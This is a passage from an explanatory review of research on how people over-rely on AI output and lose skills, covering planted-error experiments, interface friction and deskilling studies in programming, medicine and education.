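Participants also explained why they hadn't thought critically. Eighty-three mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they lacked time. One sales representative had little time to consider the AI's answers because missing a daily quota could mean losing the job. Fifty-eight people found it hard to inspect the output, often because they didn't know the subject. Eleven said checking wasn't their job, including a marketing writer whose colleagues verified the text afterwards. That can be sensible, provided the colleagues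 don't assume the writer has already checked it.

The survey doesn't show how much people actually checked. Participants sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically, particularly when they liked the AI's answer. Before answering, they also read examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code, which may have made them more likely to report thinking critically. Nobody assessed whether the output was correct in the 936 examples of AI use, so the survey can't distinguish over-reliance from well-placed trust. The sample was also young (72% were under 35), and everyone in it used AI regularly.

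### Planting errors for professionals to find

Researchers can measure how often people accept wrong AI output by putting errors into it deliberately. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in fewer than half of cases, and inexperienced ones in only a fifth.

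Newer experiments use chatbots like those people have at work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

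About 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given some flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These differences understate the effect of an error, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on the cases with sound recommendations, they diagnosed only about 62% of the remaining cases correctly.

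Doctors were therefore still right more often than not when the AI was wrong. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice instead of following bad advice. It also had no untrained group, so the doctors' twenty hours of training may have helped, though it evidently didn't fully protect them from bad advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below baseline, while correct ones greatly increased it. Whether such an assistant does more good than harm therefore depends on how often it is wrong, and experiments that plant errors set that rate artificially high.

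Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated deference to AI from deference in general. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with five answers and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four of the answers identified as correct, which made a fair mark 8, and others saw only one, which made a fair mark 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

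Teachers could find the error with little more than counting. Yet when the original mark was three points too harsh, their own marks were still wrong by an average of about 1.4 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and about 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's, roughly half the original error in either case. When the original mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

Goulas and colleagues emphasise that the AI label increased the remaining error by 22%, but that figure comes from a regression, and the simple averages differ by only 14%. The weight teachers gave to a wrong mark from any source is more striking. They also rated the AI grader well below a human one for qualities such as ability and fairness, so a low opinion of AI doesn't necessarily protect people from its errors. However, the pupil was imaginary, and each teacher's only reward was a 50-cent donation to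 charity. Teachers might have checked more carefully if their own pupil had stood to lose three marks.

### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven reasoning puzzles to people who weren't recruited as professionals. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 359 people worked in a laboratory, and two thirds of them could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short, confident explanation each time.

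People consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, those who had consulted it followed its answer 80% of the time. That figure overstates the AI's effect, because its mistake was the one that people tend to make by themselves. People without AI solved only 46% of the puzzles, while people with access to it solved 31.5% when it was wrong. If the whole drop came from the puzzles on which they consulted it, each consultation reduced the chance of a correct answer by about 27 percentage points.

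| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Doctors in Pakistan, first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | about 62% (estimate) |
| Laboratory participants, puzzles | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the groups. In particular, the radiologists saw every suggestion, while the doctors and the laboratory participants could ignore the AI.

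Access to the AI also raised people's confidence to 77%, compared with 65% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't clearly fall as they received more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

In a second experiment, time pressure did not make people follow the AI's wrong answers more often. People with 30 seconds for each puzzle followed them 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people with no limit. But 30 seconds is barely enough to type a question and read a reply, so the experiment does not closely match the situation of the sales representative with a quota, for whom asking the AI is the quickest way to finish. Workers' own accounts suggest that hurry sometimes increases over-reliance, though the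 experiment gives reason to doubt that it always does.

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Someone who knows nothing about a subject may be wise to follow an AI that is right about it 98% of the time.

There is also some evidence that professionals don't simply copy AI output in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial of a chatbot called PreA, in which the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the clinical notes of doctors whose consultations PreA had assisted from those of other doctors. They call this compelling evidence that doctors weren't directly adopting AI-generated content, which is too strong. The notes would also look alike if PreA's assessments mostly matched what the doctors would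 have written anyway, and nobody planted errors to see whether doctors would reject them. The trial's advantage over the planted-error experiments is that its doctors were treating real patients.

### Making people answer first

If accepting the AI's answer is the easy choice, a designer can add a step that makes people think. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. For example, the designer can ask for a person's own answer before showing the AI's, or make the person wait for the AI's answer.

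The standard reference is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, measures such as a compulsory wait reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the measures that reduced over-reliance the most, and the measures helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

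Answering first works because people notice when the AI's answer differs from their own. The analyst already had a discount rate of 8% in mind when the assistant recommended 10%, so she had to ask which was right. If she had started with a blank cell, 10% might have seemed obvious. Answering first would not help the project manager, because he has no idea when the customs rule takes effect and guessing would only show him that he doesn't know.

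In a more recent study from Microsoft Research and University College London, 21 people worked on a complex investment decision with two AI assistants. RecommendAI offered recommendations, while ExtendAI had people explain their reasoning before it gave feedback. ExtendAI encouraged deeper reflection, and people found its feedback easier to fit into their own thinking. But the feedback often repeated what they already thought, which risked reinforcing their biases. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas, although some people found its recommendations hard to understand or trust.

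Microsoft Research suggests that building on people's own reasoning may be the more effective approach. The comparison gives some support for this as a way to keep people involved, but it looked at how they reasoned with the tools, so it doesn't show whether ExtendAI helps them catch wrong recommendations. Writing out their reasoning could even make people less willing to abandon a mistake.

### Questions, critiques and explanations

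An assistant can also ask a question instead of giving an answer or explanation. For the rent, it might ask, "Does this lease cover all of the shops?" Lee and colleagues cite research in which people judged logic better when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. A question directs the analyst's attention without requiring her to do the whole calculation first. But this depends on the assistant identifying the weak point, and an assistant that has misread the lease may ask about something else.

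A provocation is a short critique attached to the AI's output, such as "This rate assumes that the chain can renew every lease." Sarkar and colleagues propose assistants that point out tensions between sources and offer other interpretations of data while helping to write a report. Provocations are attractive because people can read them in seconds, but each is one more piece of AI output to judge, and a page with three critiques in the margin might look as if someone has already reviewed it. Researchers would need to plant errors in both the output and the critiques to find out whether provocations reduce over-reliance.

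*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews evidence that ordinary explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the sentence from the customs regulation appeared beside the date, the manager could compare the two at a glance. A persuasive paragraph about trade policy would only make the date seem more credible. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations, which beginners are poorly equipped to tell from correct ones, made the students significantly less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant benefit.

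### Showing uncertainty

Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Reading it takes almost no effort, but it applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the analyst decide which figure to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial whose title says that such warnings fail. It also describes a study in which a message discrediting AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false information on their reasoning.

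Marking particular answers as uncertain could be more useful. Suppose the assistant extracts 1,000 figures, of which 20 are wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful. If those 100 include 14 of the errors, about one in seven marked figures is wrong, compared with one in 150 of the rest. The analyst can then find most of the errors with a tenth of the work. But she will probably ignore the other 900 figures, which may be acceptable if the six remaining errors are in minor details such as the number of parking spaces, but not if one of them is in the rent.

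*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. This is efficient when the AI's confidence is justified but dangerous otherwise.

The same experiment found that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. Any design that encourages doubt could therefore lead people to reject good advice more often than bad where the AI is better than they are. A trial that counts only the wrong answers people avoided will miss the good advice they rejected.

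### What better motivation and feedback can do

The third experiment by Shaw and Nave is the best evidence here that people can reject more of an AI's wrong answers without also rejecting more of its correct ones. They paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery for more, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. Those participants rejected the AI's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, 92% of the time compared with 88%.

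This is a large improvement, but these participants still followed 58% of the wrong answers they received, even with money at stake and regular evidence that the AI was unreliable. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. The feedback would be difficult to reproduce in an office, because nobody tells the analyst within seconds whether her rent figure was right. An employer could imitate it by planting a few errors and telling people which ones they missed, but somebody would have to remove every planted error before the work went out.

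### Saving friction for high stakes

Any forced pause or question costs time on every output, including the great majority that are correct. Suppose a step takes the analyst half a minute per figure, and increases her chance of catching an error by 22 percentage points, as money and feedback did for the puzzles. If 2% of the figures are wrong, the time spent for each additional error caught is

0.5 ÷ (0.02 × 0.22) = 114 minutes

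Spending that much time is well worth it to avoid 40 hours' work on the rent, but not to avoid half an hour's work on parking spaces. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has tested such a step on her figures. By the same formula, if a better model gets only 0.2% of the figures wrong, the step takes 19 hours for each additional error it catches. A more reliable assistant therefore makes it harder for designers to justify slowing everybody down, and it may also leave people less prepared for the error that does occur.

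Working out an answer before seeing the AI's takes time and adds to the analyst's mental load, and she may have turned to the assistant because she was already overloaded. If she dislikes the step, she may type anything to get past it or switch to a tool without it. The benefits may also go to people who need them least. In the first puzzle experiment, people who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability were already better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, and the 2021 experiment found that forcing helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard.

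These drawbacks are a reason to use friction mainly where an error would be serious or hard to reverse. People already seem to work roughly this way. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 116 of the 319 participants said fear of bad consequences made them think critically. According to Microsoft Research's summary, people reported more effort on high-stakes tasks with AI than without it, and less on routine ones.

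Lee and colleagues nevertheless warn against thinking critically only when the stakes are high, because people who never practise on routine work may be unable to do it when they need to. High stakes are also hard to recognise in time. The project manager would have called the customs date routine, just as six participants in the study of recorded meetings at first accepted the AI's list of their goals. Software could attach the extra step to certain actions, such as fixing a launch date or sending a valuation to a client, so that it wouldn't have to judge the importance of each message. The manager would then have to open the message before he could enter March.

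For routine work, the analyst could check one figure in 20, chosen at random. If each check takes 5 minutes, this adds an average of 15 seconds per figure. The checks would keep her in practice and give her some idea of the error rate, which she needs to decide what she can safely leave unchecked. She would learn the error rate slowly, however, because if 2% of figures were wrong, she would find only about two errors in her first hundred checks. She would do better to pool her results with colleagues who use the same assistant for similar documents.

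## What people can do once the assistant is gone

By checking one figure in 20, the analyst also practises work she would have to do herself if the assistant were unavailable. Suppose it goes down on the morning a client needs a valuation, and she has to build a cash-flow forecast alone for the first time in a year. She may take longer than she used to, make mistakes she would once have avoided, or put the job off until the assistant is back. Nobody could have predicted this from the forecasts she produced with its help.

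### Testing people without the assistant

The test for dependency is to take the assistant away and see how people do alone. Their results with the assistant aren't enough, because a good result may be entirely due to the software. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite research that described AI as an "exoskeleton" for non-technical consultants, because the technical abilities it gave them disappeared when they lost access. The consultants may never have had those abilities without AI, in which case they lost no skills of their own.

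The test therefore needs to compare the analyst's score with both her own earlier score and the scores of similar colleagues who never had an assistant. Suppose she scored 60 out of 100 on an unaided valuation before she got the assistant, and scores 62 a year later. Her own scores show no loss. But if those colleagues went from 60 to 75, she may have learned 13 points less because she used the assistant. Comparing their scores only at the end of the year would show the gap, but not whether she had forgotten something or failed to learn it. A good experiment tests people before and after, and assigns the assistant at random.

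The timing of the test also matters. People who have just lost a tool may be annoyed or out of rhythm for ten minutes and then work as well as ever, so a poor result right after they lose the AI doesn't establish dependency.

### Not learning, forgetting and giving up

A junior analyst who has always had AI build her forecasts may never learn to build one. People learn such work partly by getting stuck, finding out why and trying again, and they don't need to do that when an assistant supplies the answer. An experienced analyst's skill may fade without practice. Or she may keep the skill but apply it less carefully, because she is used to software catching what she misses.

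Either of them may also give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect tasks to take that long, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They also have fewer chances to find out what they can do by themselves, and may abandon problems they could have solved.

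### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin's experiment, run through a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, concerns skills that people never learn. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that kept counting while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everybody had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. Then, without AI, they all took a 14-question quiz on Trio.

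On a 27-point scale, the programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower than those who had not (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is 15% of 27. Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without.

The AI group didn't clearly save time in exchange, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

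Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The group without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. The gap in quiz scores was also largest on questions about debugging, or finding and diagnosing errors in code.

The researchers then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

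| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find, fix or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
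| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so the benefit apparently came from thinking about the code rather than from the time spent typing it.

These groups are very small, and the experiment didn't assign people to them. A programmer who asks how a concept works may be more curious or more capable to begin with. The experiment shows that access to this assistant reduced learning on average, but not that the people who delegated everything would have learned as much as the others by asking better questions.

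Participants also had little reason to learn. The researchers told them to finish as fast as possible and paid everyone a flat $150, and nobody needed Trio afterwards. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the gap might have closed the next time participants used the library. Agents leave people even less to do, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to reduce learning further. That is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant.

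The researchers also had trouble keeping online participants from using AI in their pilot studies. In one pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next, despite explicit warnings. For the main study, the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues tested persistence in three randomised experiments with US adults recruited online. In each, people solved a series of problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and neither mistakes nor skips affected their pay.

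| Last three problems, without AI | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, repeat | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved by people who had just had AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved by people who never had it | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped by people who had just had AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped by people who never had it | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. This rule excluded about 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so the AI group probably contained more people who were bad at fractions.

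In the repeat, the researchers excluded some people based on a short test given before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved was six percentage points, down from 17. That gap was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipping was not (p = 0.24). In the reading experiment, both differences were clear. All three experiments found that people did worse unaided after using AI, but the evidence that they also gave up sooner is less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests.

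In the repeat, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who never had AI.

Liu and colleagues infer that the harm is concentrated among people who ask for answers, but they note that the comparison doesn't establish cause. Their caution is justified, because the 12% who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, far more than the people who had no AI to use. Those who ignored it were therefore probably better at fractions or more motivated, and those who asked for answers probably less so, even though the groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start.

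*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence pointing the same way. In its logic-puzzle experiment, people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Again, this may be because people who struggle with puzzles are more likely to ask.

An analyst with a client waiting can't skip a forecast as easily as a study volunteer can skip a fraction problem. Liu and colleagues ran sessions of about 15 minutes, and they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or grow with daily use.

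### Endoscopists on days without AI

Skilled professionals have more to lose than volunteers solving fraction problems. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000, and the group averaged almost 28 years of experience.

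In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and a random schedule determined which days it was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648 (p = 0.009). When the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%.

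Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors performed nearly as many examinations without AI as before. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping find growths. If they are right, the doctors kept their skill but used it less carefully.

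The study did not include clinics that never introduced AI, so something else that changed that winter may explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

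*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3% after its removal, which was not significantly different from the starting level.

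Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. Doctors in Poland still had AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped using it. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a fall of roughly five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

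*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial, describes another study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years and found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better even without it. However, developers of the AI system took part in the study, and doctors can improve in three years for many reasons. Together, the three studies suggest that the Polish result is a warning worth following up, but they don't show that AI generally erodes doctors' skill.

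### "Cognitive debt"

The best-known study of how AI affects its users, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), looked at essay writing. Its researchers, led from the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "cognitive debt" for the mental drawbacks of relying on AI. The metaphor comes from software. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Ward Cunningham used "debt" in 1992 to describe how shipping immature code saves time now but causes trouble later.

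Fifty-four people from universities around Boston each wrote three short essays over several months. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used Google without AI answers, and a third had no tools. Everyone had 20 minutes per essay and wore an electrode cap that recorded EEG. The researchers used these recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how closely activity in different parts of the brain was linked.

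Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. This is partly to be expected, since they may not have written the sentences they were trying to remember.

Only the fourth session resembles a withdrawal test, and it had just 18 participants. Those who had used ChatGPT swapped conditions with those who had worked without tools. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that the former ChatGPT users' brain connectivity rose when they worked alone, but not to the level of people who had never had help.

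The study has drawn detailed criticism. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants. Their main objections to the brain measurements and the conclusions are these:

- The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining clearly how they chose them or corrected for chance findings.
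- They counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of these does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall.
- The pattern was less tidy than the summary implies. In some frequency bands, ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than Google users.
- Google users quoted their essays as well as people without tools did, which doesn't fit the idea that more delegation always means more debt.
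- The results section and the discussion contradict each other about which group quoted more accurately in the final session.

Everyone in that session also wrote about a topic they had already covered. No group kept the same tool on a familiar topic, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from repetition. Even a sound measurement of connectivity would be hard to interpret. Nataliya Kosmyna, who led the study, told Nature, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that higher connectivity can mean deep engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload. She also said the study can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term.

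The phrase has nevertheless spread, and its meaning has shifted. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, uses it to describe a cycle in which delegating work weakens a person's skills and so makes further delegation more attractive. Others apply it to a software team that no longer understands its own code. In *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, Turner (2026) tells business readers that the MIT writers performed worse once they lost the tool. That claim is firmer than 18 people and contradictory quoting results can support.

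Because a debt grows over time, showing one would require following people for months and finding that the gap widens with use. A few studies of education come close. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates did worse after using AI for coursework, and the effect lasted. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve for them, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. There is hardly any similar evidence for office workers. The closest is from the endoscopy studies, which concern one very particular skill.

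### Which skills are worth keeping

People have always handed work to tools, often rightly. Shen and Tamkin point out that accounting software freed people from raw calculation to look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies. If the analyst forgets how to align the columns in a table, she has lost nothing important. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because people can easily fix syntax errors with a web search or an AI request.

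A withdrawal test also doesn't measure what people gain while they have the assistant. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them. Many described doing familiar work faster (45%), but 37% described work they couldn't do before, and some had learned new skills. The developers reported these gains themselves, and nobody tested the new skills without AI. Still, a developer who can now build a website, but only with AI's help, has gained something that a withdrawal test wouldn't show.

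Some people may also learn more with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Most of those whose practice records suggested heavier use of AI improved more slowly, but this was not true of users who had qualified for elite contests. At one contest that bans AI, newer competitors whose practice had shifted further towards this pattern tended to do better. The paper's explanation is that qualifying filters out people who use AI to avoid practice, leaving those who use it to practise more effectively. But nobody assigned AI use at random, so strong programmers may improve however they practise.

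Losing a skill is a cost when the worker still has to supervise the AI. In the earlier example of the bakery chain's rent, a five-minute check had an 80% chance of catching an error and saved an average of 38 minutes. If the analyst gets so out of practice that she would catch only 40% of errors, the same check saves an average of 19 minutes. The check is still worth making, but she misses three times as many errors when she does it. The large gap in debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code have to find its faults. This would be less of a concern if AI could reliably check its own work.

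Lacking a skill also matters when people may have to take over at short notice, or when they need the skill to learn something else. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but which children need to understand before they can learn algebra. A firm has a similar problem if its junior analysts never build forecasts, because in ten years they will be approving them.

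### Hints, and time without AI

The best-supported remedy is an assistant that gives hints instead of answers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and others in which high-school students did worse unaided after practising mathematics with GPT-4. A version that guided students step by step reduced the harm but didn't remove it. The better results of people who asked for hints about fractions, or for explanations of Trio, also support this remedy, but less strongly, because those people chose how to use the AI.

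The programmers who asked only about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. Some companies now offer settings meant to build understanding, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, although Shen and Tamkin didn't test them. Liu and colleagues doubt that such settings will help much, because complete answers remain so tempting. They want developers to train AI to support people's long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction, which would require a way to measure those abilities.

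The order of work may also matter. In the final session of the MIT study, people who had written without tools and then got ChatGPT remembered more of their essays than earlier ChatGPT users had. This fits the idea that it helps to think before asking the assistant, but the group was small and already knew the topic.

The evidence that periods of unaided work preserve a skill is mixed. The Polish doctors had regular days without AI, and they found fewer adenomas on those days. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after they stopped using it altogether. Perhaps working without AI now and then preserves a skill but doesn't restore the habit of looking carefully, especially if nobody tells people what they missed. The analyst could build one forecast a month herself before she sees the AI's, then go through the differences. That would give her practice and feedback, though nobody has tested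 whether once a month is enough.
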